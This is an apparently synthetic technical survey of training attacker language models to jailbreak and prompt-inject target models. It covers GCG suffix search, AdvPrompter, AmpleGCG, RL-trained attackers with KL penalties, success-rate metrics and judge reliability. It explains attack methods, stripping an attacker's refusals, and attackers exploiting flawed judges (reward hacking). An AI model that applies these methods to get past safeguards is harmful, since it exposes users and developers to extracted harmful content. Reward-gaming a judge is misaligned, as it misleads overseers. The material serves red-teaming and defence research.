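# Training attacker models on open weights for automated red teaming of language models

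## What an attacker model is and whose weights its training needs

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before someone hostile does. People first red-teamed language models by writing prompts by hand. Automated red teaming gives part of this work to software. In one form, the software is an attacker model, which is a language model trained to write prompts that make another model, the target, misbehave.

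The misbehaviour mostly takes one of two forms. In a jailbreak, a prompt gets the target to produce something that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the target obeys an instruction contained in a web page, email or other material that it reads while working for someone else. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical browser agent that opens a user's unread mail, finds a planted instruction and forwards the user's tax documents to a stranger.

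Developers build attackers partly because human testers cannot keep up. Nikhil Kandpal, a researcher at OpenAI, says in MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) that as models gain access to files, websites and other software, "the risk surface grows and the blast radius also grows". Developers also want training data to teach the target to resist attacks that worked on it, which takes more attacks, and more varied ones, than people can write. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its strongest attacker to date, gives both reasons.

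### One round of training

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, trained an attacker on 4,664 prompt-injection goals and kept another 1,102 for testing. One such goal might be to make the target urge daily exercise on a user who had asked about something else. The attacker receives the goal and writes a passage, which the training software places in a web page that the target reads before replying to the user. Another language model, the judge, then answers whether the reply urges daily exercise, and the probability it assigns to "yes" becomes the attacker's score. The training algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make high-scoring passages more likely, and the process repeats with the next goal. The target's weights stay fixed throughout.

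A judge can also be a simple rule or a purpose-built classifier. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) had a large language model write a scoring rubric for each goal and a second model apply it. Their best-performing scale gave −0.2 if the attacker's output contained no usable attack, 0 if the attack failed and 1 if it worked.

The attacker learns to produce whatever the judge rewards, even when the judge is wrong. Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker can score well by finding a weakness in the judge without finding one in the target. Padmakumar and colleagues saw a similar problem in early experiments, when they used an automatic detector for a single goal directly as the attacker's reward. The attacks became simpler, and more of them exploited the detector.

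### How the attacker's weights change

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. It can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory when the model has billions of them. Training a LoRA adapter is more common and takes less memory, because it freezes the original weights and adjusts only a small set of added ones. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights in the original model, about 16.8 million, an adapter of rank 8 adds two smaller tables with 65,536 weights between them, or 0.4% as many. Multiplying the two smaller tables gives the correction to the original one.

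If the developer already has successful attacks, the attacker can learn by imitating them, which is supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning needs only scores, and the usual way to turn scores into changes of weights is the policy gradient. ("Policy" is the field's word for a model that chooses actions, in this case words.) Write π(p | g) for the probability that the attacker writes prompt p when its goal is g, and R(p) for the average score that p earns once the target has replied and the judge has read the reply. The attacker's expected score J is a sum over all the prompts it might write:

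J = Σ π(p | g) R(p)

Changing the attacker's weights changes the probabilities π(p | g). It leaves R(p) alone, because the target and the judge are the same as before. So the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change of weights raises the expected score fastest, is

∇J = Σ R(p) ∇π(p | g) = E[ R(p) ∇ log π(p | g) ]

where E is the average over prompts that the attacker writes. In practice the software samples a handful of prompts, collects their scores, and makes each prompt more likely in proportion to its score. Many versions first subtract the average score of the handful, so that prompts that did worse than average become less likely.

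Unrestrained, this update can push the attacker towards strange text that happens to score well. The standard restraint is a KL penalty, which measures how far the attacker's word probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the attacker as it was before training, and subtracts a multiple of that distance from the reward. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gets the reference model without a separate copy by switching off the LoRA adapter, which leaves the original model.

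### Gradients through the attacker and gradients through the target

In the formula above, the target appears only in the number R(p), so the training software does not have to compute gradients through the target, which can run on another company's servers and return only text. The software does have to compute gradients through the attacker, so it needs the attacker's weights in a trainable form.

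Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft trained attackers from Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion open weights, which anyone can download and train further. The target was GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model, and the attackers' updates used only text rated by a judge. With up to five turns of conversation per goal, the best attacker got harmful replies on 90% of held-out goals from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. GPT-4.1 was also the judge during training, which might have inflated the result, but a separate classifier made the final count.

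Trainable weights for the attacker can come from several sources. OpenAI trains its own models, while the Microsoft group and the NVIDIA group (Padmakumar and colleagues) downloaded theirs. A developer can also use a closed fine-tuning service, which trains the provider's model on the developer's data but keeps the weights. The provider's filters and contract terms apply to this training.

Separately, attacks differ in how much of the target the attacker's developer can see. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, uses two levels, white-box and black-box. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) also has a grey-box level between them, because some services return each reply with the probabilities of its words.

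| Access to the target | What the developer of the attack can use | A method of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights and gradients | GCG, a search that follows the target's gradients to pick the pieces of a text suffix |
| Grey-box | Output probabilities | AdvPrompter, an attacker trained on suffixes that made a compliant reply more probable |
| Black-box | Replies only | The reinforcement learning of Bullwinkel and colleagues, which uses a judge's score of each reply |

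White-box access helps less with writing attack prompts than one might expect. Text is made of discrete tokens, so a gradient is only a rough guide to which token to replace and with what, and Paulus and colleagues found good attacks without using the target's gradients. They also point out that anyone who has the target's weights can fine-tune it to produce harmful replies, without a clever prompt. The practical reason to attack an open model with prompts is therefore often transfer, the hope that the same prompt will work on a closed model.

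Real systems do not always fit these labels. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind OpenAI's announcement, describes its attacker's access as black-box with a limited number of queries. But the attacker often received the target's word probabilities too, which makes its access grey-box by the table's definitions. The attacker that OpenAI built for its Atlas browser could read the target's private reasoning, which the company does not show to outsiders. Both kinds of information give a developer's own attacker a view of the target that an outsider would lack, though neither is a gradient.

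### Counting successes

Most results in this field are attack success rates (ASRs). ASR@k is the share of test goals for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a team tests an attacker on ten goals, with five attempts at each. The attacker succeeds on every attempt for two goals, on exactly one attempt after the first for each of three others, and on no attempts for the remaining five. ASR@1 is then 20% and ASR@5 is 50%. Thirteen of the fifty attempts succeeded, so the average over all attempts is 26%.

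All three figures describe the same attacker, but publications use different ones under the same name. Wallace and colleagues count a test case as a success if at least one attack works, while OpenAI averages over all attempts for one of its charts. ASR@k with a large k is the relevant number for someone who needs a single harmful answer and can keep trying, while the average may be the relevant one for a service with a fixed volume of hostile traffic.

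The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded matters as much as the count. When Paulus and colleagues replaced a judge that looked for refusal phrases with a stricter one based on GPT-4, success rates fell by 10 to 15%, though the ranking of the methods did not change. Xu and colleagues object to using the success rate as the sole measure, because an attack with a high rate may not repeat it on the next run, and two attacks with equal rates may exploit different weaknesses.

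### Searching afresh, or asking an untrained model

A red team can automate attacks without training an attacker. GCG, for example, searches for each prompt from scratch. Paulus and colleagues found that GCG and a similar method took a little over 20 minutes per prompt on average, while their trained attacker took one to two seconds, after 16 to 20 hours of training on two A100 graphics processors. The field calls this amortisation, because the time spent on training is spread over all later prompts. If the hardware was comparable, training saves time overall after about forty to sixty prompts, so a red team that wants thousands will train an attacker, while someone with a single goal has little reason to.

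Amortising the search across goals lowers the success rate. Against Vicuna-7b, a small open chat model, GCG's individual searches succeeded on 99.1% of the training goals with one prompt each. The trained attacker succeeded on 56.7% with its first attempt and 93.3% within ten. But a trained attacker can make ten attempts in seconds, and it can write prompts for goals it has never seen, whereas an individual search has to start again for each one.

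The other alternative is to instruct an ordinary model to attack, without training it. In 2024, Beutel and colleagues gave an untrained baseline model a goal and an example, and it succeeded 2% of the time at prompt injection and 1% at jailbreaks, while their trained attackers reached 32 to 42% and 79 to 89%. Newer models do better without training. Padmakumar and colleagues measured a success rate of 33.89% for Qwen3-8B before training and 85% after, on the kinds of goal it had trained on. On unfamiliar kinds of goal, the rate rose only from 20.87% to 29.35%, so much of what the model learned was specific to the goals in its training.

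Refusal to take part explains only some of the gap between untrained and trained attackers. To avoid refusals, Beutel and colleagues started from a model without safety training, and *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) describes a first stage of supervised fine-tuning meant in part to loosen the attacker's own restraints. But removing refusals alone did not help when Bullwinkel and colleagues compared three versions of the same 14-billion-weight Qwen model against GPT-4.1. With one prompt per AdvBench goal, the ordinary version succeeded on about 23% of goals, a version whose refusals other training had removed on 22.5%, and the trained attacker on 79.1%. Over several turns of conversation, the figures were about 59%, 52.5% and 90%. A smaller Qwen model that reasons before it answers scored zero before attack training, because it recognised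 the task and censored itself, and 79.1% after the training had removed its refusals.

The multi-turn figure of 59% for an untrained model is a reason to doubt that an attacker needs training, since a stronger model might close the remaining gap without it. Evidence from frontier models so far suggests otherwise, though it comes from a company testing its own product. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-5.5, which was only prompted, with the trained GPT-Red in a replica of a public prompt-injection contest. GPT-5.5 roughly matched human red-teamers with a single attack and did better when it could test its attacks on the target first. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than GPT-5.5 did under either condition.

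### The same tool in other hands

An attacker model can find failures for anyone who runs it, not just for developers. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and separate from the models it sells so that others can't use the malicious skills it trained into the attacker. The Microsoft and NVIDIA papers both acknowledge this dual use. Bullwinkel and colleagues redacted their examples of successful attacks, and Padmakumar and colleagues argue that, on balance, wider access to such tools helps developers release less vulnerable systems.

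Keeping one attacker model secret protects against that model, but it does less to stop outsiders from using the same method to train their own. They can start from weights they have downloaded and train on replies from a target that they query as ordinary customers. They lack the developer's computing budget and its view of the target's reasoning, and OpenAI is counting on those two advantages to find the attacks first.

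## Supervised training on successful attacks: AdvPrompter and its relatives

The simplest way to train an attacker is to collect prompts that have already worked and train a language model to predict them. In most published versions, the prompt is the goal g in its original wording with a suffix s after it. The attacker then learns to minimise

− Σ log π(s | g)

where the sum runs over the collected pairs of goals and suffixes, and π(s | g) is the probability that the attacker writes s when its goal is g. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and any open model of moderate size can learn this way. The harder part is finding enough successful attacks to learn from.

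### AmpleGCG: learning from a gradient search

One source of successful attacks is GCG, which uses the target's gradients to search for a suffix that makes the target begin its reply with a compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is". Its loss is −log P(y | g, s), where P is the probability the target assigns to the opening y given the request g and the suffix s. Each run returns only the suffix with the lowest loss. Newer searches, such as the one in *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), still use this loss.

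Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found that GCG discards most of the successful suffixes it generates. They tested it with 30 goals on Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 Meta model. The lowest-loss suffix worked for 20% of the goals. When they tried every candidate from the search, at least one worked for 77% of the goals, and those goals averaged about 12,000 working suffixes each.

The loss is a poor guide because it sums over all the tokens of the opening, while the first token largely decides what follows. Suppose the opening has ten tokens. With one suffix, the target gives the first token a probability of 1% and each of the others 99%. With another suffix, it gives every token a probability of 60%. The losses are 4.70 and 5.11, so GCG ranks the first suffix higher, even though the target will almost certainly start with something else, probably a refusal, and continue from there. Liao and Sun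 saw this pattern in the low-loss suffixes that failed.

AmpleGCG is a non-chat Llama-2-7B trained on pairs of goals and successful GCG suffixes. The GCG search covered 445 AdvBench goals, and the training data includes every working suffix for the 318 goals where the search succeeded against both Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B. AmpleGCG writes 200 suffixes for a new goal in about four seconds. In a test on 100 goals outside the training set, at least one of the 200 suffixes worked against Llama-2-7B-chat for 99% of goals (an ASR@200 of 99%). Running GCG separately on the same goals took 122 hours and succeeded on 1% of them, or 16% when every candidate suffix counted.

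That comparison favours AmpleGCG, because Liao and Sun deliberately took 56 of the 100 test goals from those on which the individual searches had already failed, so the searches could not have scored above 44%. The 56 goals were also easier than this suggests, since a set of 257 universal GCG suffixes, each optimised for many goals at once, worked on 80% of them. Still, AmpleGCG succeeded on all 56 when it had 1,000 attempts at each, and none of its suffixes appeared among those from the individual searches, so it was doing more than copying them.

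Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied what makes this kind of training work in *AmpleGCG-Plus*. Starting from a pre-trained model helped, even though GCG's suffixes are gibberish. An attacker with pre-trained weights reached a 93% success rate within 100 attempts, against 78% for one that started from random weights. Training on all the successful suffixes, about a hundred times as many as before, raised the 93% to 96%. Using a stricter judge to remove about 1.6 million pairs from the training data then raised the rate to 99%. Some of the "successes" in the original data had evidently taught the attacker to get replies that were neither refusals nor harmful.

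A high success rate over 200 attempts can also hide how rarely an attacker succeeds on a single attempt. *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a 16% success rate for AmpleGCG against Llama-2 with one attempt per goal.

### AdvPrompter's loss

AmpleGCG can only be as good as the search that supplied its data, and it inherits the gibberish. A filter can spot gibberish by its perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. AdvPrompter, the attacker that Paulus and colleagues built at Meta, does its own searching and aims for readable suffixes. Its loss has two terms:

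L(g, s) = − Σ (1/t) log P(yₜ | g, s, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − λ Σ log B(sₜ | g, s₁…sₜ₋₁)

The first sum runs over the tokens of the compliant opening y, and P is again the target's probability. The sum resembles GCG's loss except for the factor 1/t, which gives the first token ten times the weight of the tenth. In the example of the two suffixes, the weighted losses are 4.62 and 1.50, so the order reverses and the more promising suffix now has the lower loss.

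The second sum measures readability. B is the probability that a pre-trained model, here Llama-2-7B without chat training, gives to each token of the suffix, and λ is the weight on this sum. Paulus and colleagues used λ = 100 for most targets and 150 for Llama-2-7B-chat.

With this term, AdvPrompter's suffixes against Vicuna-7B had an average perplexity of 12, compared with 91,473 for universal GCG suffixes. A perplexity of 12 means that the base model was about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. The base model predicted GCG's suffixes less well than uniform guessing over Llama-2's vocabulary, which would give a perplexity of about 32,000. AdvPrompter's suffixes were less readable against Llama-2-7B-chat, which was harder to attack. Their perplexity rose to 87, and Kumar and colleagues found in their own tests on that model that the suffixes could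 still look unnatural.

### Searching and imitating in turn

AdvPrompter's training alternates between a search for better suffixes and supervised fine-tuning on what the search finds.

The search builds a suffix one token at a time and keeps four partial suffixes, or beams, at each step. For each beam, the training software draws 48 possible next tokens from the attacker's predictions. It appends each one, measures the probability the target now assigns to the compliant opening, and computes the loss. It then randomly selects four of the extended suffixes to continue with, favouring those with low losses. The randomness keeps the search from settling too early on a suffix that only starts well. After at most 30 tokens, the software saves the suffix with the lowest loss. The search also penalises suffixes that the current attacker would be unlikely to write, because they would be hard for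 it to learn.

The saved suffixes go into a replay buffer, which holds 256 past suffixes and gives priority to those that broke the target and had a low loss. After searching on a batch of eight goals, the software draws examples from the buffer and updates the attacker's LoRA adapter eight times. Finding each suffix takes a lot of computation, and the buffer lets the attacker learn from it more than once. The buffer also keeps some variety in the training data. The updated attacker, which proposes slightly better suffixes, is then used for the next batch.

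The two steps improve each other. Early in training, the search finds worse suffixes than AutoDAN, a gradient-based search for readable prompts, because an untrained attacker proposes poor tokens. As the attacker learns, more of its 48 proposed tokens are good, and the search eventually matches or overtakes AutoDAN.

This also explains why AdvPrompter needs only the target's log-probabilities. AutoDAN uses the target's gradients to choose which tokens to try, then runs the target on each one to find the best. AdvPrompter gets its candidate tokens from the attacker, so it needs the target only to score them. Requiring readable suffixes also helps, because it rules out most of the vocabulary before the target is run. AutoDAN evaluates about 2,048 candidates for each token it adds, while AdvPrompter evaluates 48 per beam.

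That is still a lot of queries. With four beams and 30 tokens, one search scores up to 5,616 candidates. AdvPrompter's training went through 312 goals ten times, for about 17.5 million candidates in all. This is manageable with an open model on one's own hardware, but much less so with a paid service. The service would also have to report the probability of a reply that the attacker's developer chooses, and some services report no probabilities. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) lists them as unavailable for both Claude models it attacked. AdvPrompter's training is grey-box in principle, but Paulus and colleagues ran it only on open models.

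### Why the attacker does not learn directly from the loss

Paulus and colleagues rejected, for two reasons, a more obvious design that skips the search. In that design, the attacker would write a suffix, and the resulting loss would be backpropagated through the target to update the attacker's weights by gradient descent.

The suffix consists of discrete tokens, so a slight change in the attacker's weights usually leaves a chosen token unchanged and occasionally replaces it with a different one. Because the output doesn't change smoothly with the weights, gradients can't be backpropagated from the target's input to the attacker.

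Repairing the chain would not solve the other problem. The attacker generates each token based on the tokens before it, so an update that changes the third token also changes the context for all the later ones. Paulus and colleagues compare this to a robot arm with many joints. If all the joints adjust at once to orient their own segments, each has to keep correcting for the movements of the joints before it. The task is easy if one knows the correct angle for each joint and can set each one separately.

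Supervised fine-tuning is a relatively easy way to train an attacker on suffixes found by search. When the attacker learns to predict the tenth token of a saved suffix, its input includes the suffix's first nine tokens, even if the model would have generated different ones. This technique, called teacher forcing, keeps changes to early tokens from disturbing the training of later ones.

Reinforcement learning avoids the broken chain as well, but the group's attempt with PPO did not produce an effective attacker.

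### Results on open targets

Paulus and colleagues used 60% of AdvBench's 520 goals for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The attacker was again the plain Llama-2-7B. The table gives success rates on the 104 test goals by keyword matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. For comparison, the table also includes universal suffixes from GCG and AutoDAN, which are the same for every goal.

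| Target | AdvPrompter, ASR@10 / ASR@1 | Universal GCG | Universal AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 87.5 / 33.4% | 82.7 / 36.7% | 84.9 / 63.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 67.5 / 19.5% | 81.2 / 29.4% | 78.4 / 23.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1 / 54.3% | 99.0 / 46.2% | 86.5 / 51.9% |
| Falcon-7B | 98.1 / 78.8% | 90.2 / 58.5% | 90.3 / 60.8% |
| Pythia-12B | 100 / 80.3% | 100 / 96.8% | 100 / 96.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 7.7 / 1.0% | 2.1 / 1.0% | 2.1 / 1.0% |
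| Llama-2-7B-chat, after a warm start | 46.1 / 12.5% | – | – |

With one attempt, AdvPrompter does better than both the universal GCG and universal AutoDAN suffixes on only two of the six targets. On Vicuna-7B, the AutoDAN suffix succeeds almost twice as often as AdvPrompter. AdvPrompter's advantage is that extra attempts take little compute, but even with ten attempts it does worse than universal GCG on Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B.

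Llama-2-7B-chat is the exception to the high scores, largely because the attacker had trouble getting started. The search can only choose among tokens that the attacker proposes, and an untrained attacker proposes hardly any that affect a well-defended target. Paulus and colleagues gave the attacker a warm start by training it on suffixes that the search had found against Vicuna-13B, then resumed normal training against Llama-2. This raised ASR@10 from 7.7% to 46.1%. The attacker already had plenty of successes to learn from on the other targets, and the warm start made little difference there except on Vicuna-13B, where ASR@10 rose to 74.7%.

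The test goals are also less new to the attacker than the 60/20/20 split suggests. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among AdvBench's 520 goals. If these were spread evenly across the split, about 14 were in the training set and five in the test set. Even so, AdvPrompter's ASR@1 on Vicuna-7B dropped from 56.7% on training goals to 33.4% on test goals, and the drop might be larger for goals with no near-duplicates in the training set.

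### Some goals are much harder than others

The measured ASR@10 for Vicuna-7B, 87.5%, is lower than it would be if every attempt had the same 33.4% chance of success on every goal. In that case, the chance that all ten attempts fail would be 0.666¹⁰, or 1.7%, and ASR@10 would be 98.3%.

The gap means the chance of success varies a lot from goal to goal. For instance, a 38% chance per attempt on 88% of the goals and no chance on the rest would roughly match both measured rates. The true distribution is surely less simple, but extra attempts clearly help little on some goals. For Llama-2-7B-chat after the warm start, the same calculation gives a predicted ASR@10 of 74%, compared with a measured 46.1%, so the difficulty of goals varied even more for that model.

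The formula is easy to misuse in the other direction. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would reach about 60% after 90 independent attempts, even though the attack is no better. They warn that real requests differ in difficulty and may not follow the curve. Extrapolating from a one-attempt rate will therefore tend to overstate how often repeated attempts succeed.

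### What the keyword judge counts

Keyword matching produces both false negatives and false positives. In one example from Paulus and colleagues, the target opened with an apology and then gave the harmful material anyway, and the judge counted the attack as a failure. In another case, the suffix changed the meaning of the request, and the judge counted the attack as a success even though the target gave only harmless advice about preventing the behaviour.

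Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT, a judge that is meant to measure how much a reply would help someone who wanted the harmful information. A language model reads the reply, decides whether it is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A compliant reply that is fully convincing (5) but only moderately specific (3) would score 0.75. A refusal or an answer with no useful content scores 0.

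To test the judges, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored replies 0.484 higher than the people did on average, while StrongREJECT scored them only 0.012 higher. Keyword matching also tended to put the 17 attack methods in the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −0.39 against the human ratings, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT. Part of the reason is that attacks which get past a model's refusals often make its answers worse, so the model answers without giving useful information.

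AdvPrompter's scores are lower under StrongREJECT than under keyword matching, though the drop is smaller than one might expect from these figures. On Vicuna-7B they fall from 87.5% to 72.8% with ten attempts and from 33.4% to 22.7% with one. (The StrongREJECT figures average the best score for each goal, so a partly useful answer counts in part.) The ranking of the methods, which Paulus and colleagues describe as unchanged, is the same under both measures with ten attempts but changes with one attempt on Mistral-7B, where AdvPrompter leads the universal GCG suffix under keyword matching, 54.3% to 46.2%, and trails it under StrongREJECT, 35.1% to 41.4%.

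Another problem is that some targets comply without any attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified AdvBench requests to Vicuna-7B. By keyword matching, 30% of the replies were successes, and by StrongREJECT's criteria, applied with a Qwen3 model, 24% were. Those rates are close to AdvPrompter's success rate with one attempt (ASR@1). The two experiments used different settings and keyword lists, so their rates are not directly comparable, but much of AdvPrompter's ASR@1 on this target may come from requests that Vicuna would have answered anyway. The main results of Paulus and colleagues include no such baseline. Llama-2-7B-chat is a cleaner test because it refused all 50 unmodified requests on the first try in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment.

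Across eight attacks and three open models, Nguyen and colleagues found an average success rate of 68.3% by keyword matching and 26.8% by the Qwen3 judge. The gap was largest for requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, which scored 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% by the judge's stricter criteria. Of the 50 Vicuna replies they reviewed, 31 had only translated the request back into English. They note that disagreement between two judges does not show which one is wrong, and nobody had checked their Qwen3 judge against human ratings the way Souly and colleagues checked the original.

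Researchers still use keyword judges because they are free and run instantly. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses one as its primary measure for about 215,000 replies, though it also reports results from a language-model judge. Published success rates also depend on more than the judge. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test suite for comparing models' resistance to attack, notes that its developers could not always reproduce the success rates in the original papers.

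### When training pays for itself

For targets with 7 billion weights, AdvPrompter takes 972 minutes to train, while GCG takes 20.6 minutes per prompt and AutoDAN takes 22.9. AdvPrompter therefore starts to save time after about 47 prompts compared with GCG, or 42 compared with AutoDAN, assuming that the searches and the training ran on comparable hardware.

If the searches ran on one graphics processor while training used two, the break-even point in processor time doubles to about 90 prompts. It also depends on how long each search takes. In Liao and Sun's tests, GCG took 73 minutes per goal against Llama-2-7B-chat. At that speed, AdvPrompter would make up for its training time after 13 or 14 prompts.

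GCG takes 5.6 hours to find a universal suffix and AutoDAN takes 6.0, and the suffix then works on any goal without further searching. Training AdvPrompter takes 16 hours, so it saves time over these searches only if someone wants three or more different suffixes.

AmpleGCG takes much longer to set up, because its training data came from individual searches on 445 goals. At 73 minutes each, those searches take about 540 hours, so a red team would have to attack more than 445 further goals before it saved any time. The team can skip the searches by training on suffixes that someone else has already collected, as Kumar and colleagues did with the data that Liao and Sun released.

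### Newer attackers built the same way

Vicuna and Llama-2 date from 2023, and no one appears to have published a replication of AdvPrompter against models from 2025 or 2026. There are a few related attackers, some with newer targets.

Sun and colleagues' attacker, ADV-LLM, also learns from its own successes. In each of five rounds, it writes suffixes using a beam search guided by the target's log-probabilities, keeps those that draw a response containing none of a list of refusal phrases, and fine-tunes on every success so far. Its sampling becomes less random each round, so it explores widely at first and later concentrates on what works. To avoid the problem AdvPrompter had with Llama-2, Sun and colleagues started the search from a suffix they wrote by hand. They also replaced GCG's standard compliant opening with one that each target tends to use when answering harmless requests. With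 one attempt per goal, ADV-LLM succeeded 54% of the time against Llama-2 and 68% against Llama-3.

Those one-attempt results are much better than AmpleGCG's 16%, but training took 1.5 to 2 days on eight A100s, roughly ten times AdvPrompter's processor time. Sun and colleagues also used all 520 AdvBench goals to build the attacker, so none are left for a clean test. They report that it generalises well to harmful requests outside the list.

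Ntais (2025), in *Jailbreak Mimicry*, used no search. He assembled 529 pairs, each matching a harmful goal with a version rewritten as part of a story or some other legitimate task. Each rewrite began as a hand-written draft, and he kept it only once it had worked on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. He then trained a LoRA adapter for Mistral-7B on these pairs. Against the same model, its prompts succeeded on 81% of 200 held-out AdvBench goals with a single attempt each. The unmodified requests succeeded on 1.5%, so nearly all of the success here came from the rewriting. The same prompts succeeded 33% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

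If the result holds up, a few hundred good examples can replace days of computation. But it comes from a single-author preprint that describes the judging inconsistently. According to the abstract, Claude Sonnet 4 scored the replies and human experts checked its scores. According to the methods section, people scored the replies first and Claude helped with the roughly 15% of cases that were unclear. Ntais also tried to train Llama-3-8B on the same task and failed completely, which he attributes to the model's safety training. Bullwinkel and colleagues overcame such refusals in a small Qwen model using reinforcement learning, so the obstacle may be the particular model or the small number of examples.

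*SALSA* (2026), the most recent attacker of this type, returns to GCG's suffixes. It fits a generative model to suffixes that GCG had optimised against several model families, so that tricks specific to one family's safety training have less influence. Unlike AmpleGCG, which tailors each suffix to the goal, SALSA models the suffixes without the goal and can produce hundreds of candidates within seconds.

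## Training an attacker by reinforcement learning

Supervised training can only start once someone has found attacks that work. With reinforcement learning, the attacker can learn from the scores of its own attempts instead. This approach is older than GCG and AdvPrompter. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compared it with three simpler ways of generating attacks with the same model.

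### Four attackers built on Gopher

Perez and colleagues used Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights, as both the attacker and the basis for the target chatbot. The attacker had to open a conversation with a question that drew an offensive reply. The judge was a much smaller version of Gopher that they had fine-tuned on conversations in which paid workers tried to provoke chatbots.

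The zero-shot attacker had no training for the task. It continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and 18,444 of its half a million questions got offensive replies. The few-shot attacker's prompt also included five of the zero-shot questions, mostly ones that had drawn offensive replies. For the supervised attacker, Perez and colleagues fine-tuned Gopher on the successful questions. They then trained that model further with A2C, a policy-gradient method, using three weights for the KL penalty.

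| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Three-word sequences that are unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
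| Paid people | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

Weakening the penalty tripled the success rate, but the questions became repetitive. With the weakest penalty, 78% of them contained the word "invisible", a case of mode collapse.

The gain from training is smaller than the table suggests. Perez and colleagues also tried few-shot prompting with a 7-billion-parameter Gopher, a fortieth of the size. When they chose its examples almost entirely from the most successful questions, it got offensive replies 13.4% of the time without any training, about the same as the reinforcement-learning attacker with the strong penalty. The few-shot questions were also more varied, although 36% of them were offensive themselves. Reinforcement learning did clearly better only at the weaker penalties, where its questions varied little. The same judge supplied the rewards and measured the success rates, so some of that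 lead may come from replies that the judge misclassified.

### Building the judge first

Perez and colleagues could use an existing collection of labelled conversations to train their judge. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue that red teaming adds little in such cases, because a developer with a good classifier for bad outputs can use it to filter those outputs. They wanted a method for failures that nobody can yet classify.

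Their method first samples a wide range of the target's outputs. People label these outputs to provide training data for a judge. The attacker, a GPT-2 model, then learns by PPO to write prompts whose completions the judge marks as bad. Its reward also includes a bonus for varied prompts, which the attacker needed to avoid mode collapse.

In the main experiment, the attacker tried to make a version of GPT-3 produce obviously false statements. Two people labelled each of 20,000 statements from the model as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. Casper and colleagues added the third label after seeing how many outputs were opinions or too vague to judge. The judge classified 30% of the model's ordinary statements as false, compared with 74% of its completions of the attacker's prompts.

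The 74% is weak evidence that the attacker elicited false statements. In validation, the judge classified as false only 44% of the statements that people had labelled false. Most of the attacker's prompts were about American politics, which the labelled statements hardly covered, and many of the published completions are broken fragments that are hard to call true or false. A simpler experiment, with GPT-2-xl as the target and toxic text as the failure, supports the method better. Toxic outputs rose from under 1% to 31%, as measured by a separate toxicity classifier.

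### The objective and one update

All these attackers maximise the expected score minus a weighted KL penalty:

J = E[ R(p) ] − β E[ log ( π(p | g) / π_ref(p | g) ) ]

Here π is the attacker, π_ref is the reference model, and both averages are over prompts p that the attacker writes for the goal g. The second average is the KL divergence, and β is its weight. An update with β = 0.1 might go as follows.

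1. The attacker receives a goal and writes a prompt, and the software records the probability of each token.
2. The target replies, and the judge gives the reply a score of 0.8.
3. The software computes how likely the reference model was to write the same prompt. Suppose the attacker is 20 times as likely to write it. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so the penalty is 0.3 and the net reward is 0.5.
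4. The software subtracts a baseline, which is the net reward it expected for this goal. If that was 0.2, the difference is 0.3. This difference is the prompt's advantage.
5. The software moves the attacker's weights in the direction of 0.3 × ∇ log π(p | g), which makes the whole prompt more likely. A negative advantage would have made it less likely.

The penalty grows as the prompt becomes more common. When the attacker is 400 times as likely as the reference model to write it, the penalty is 0.6 and the net reward is 0.2. If the baseline has not changed, the advantage is then zero, and training stops making the prompt more likely.

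The objective has an exact best solution, in which the attacker writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

π_ref(p | g) × exp( R(p) / β )

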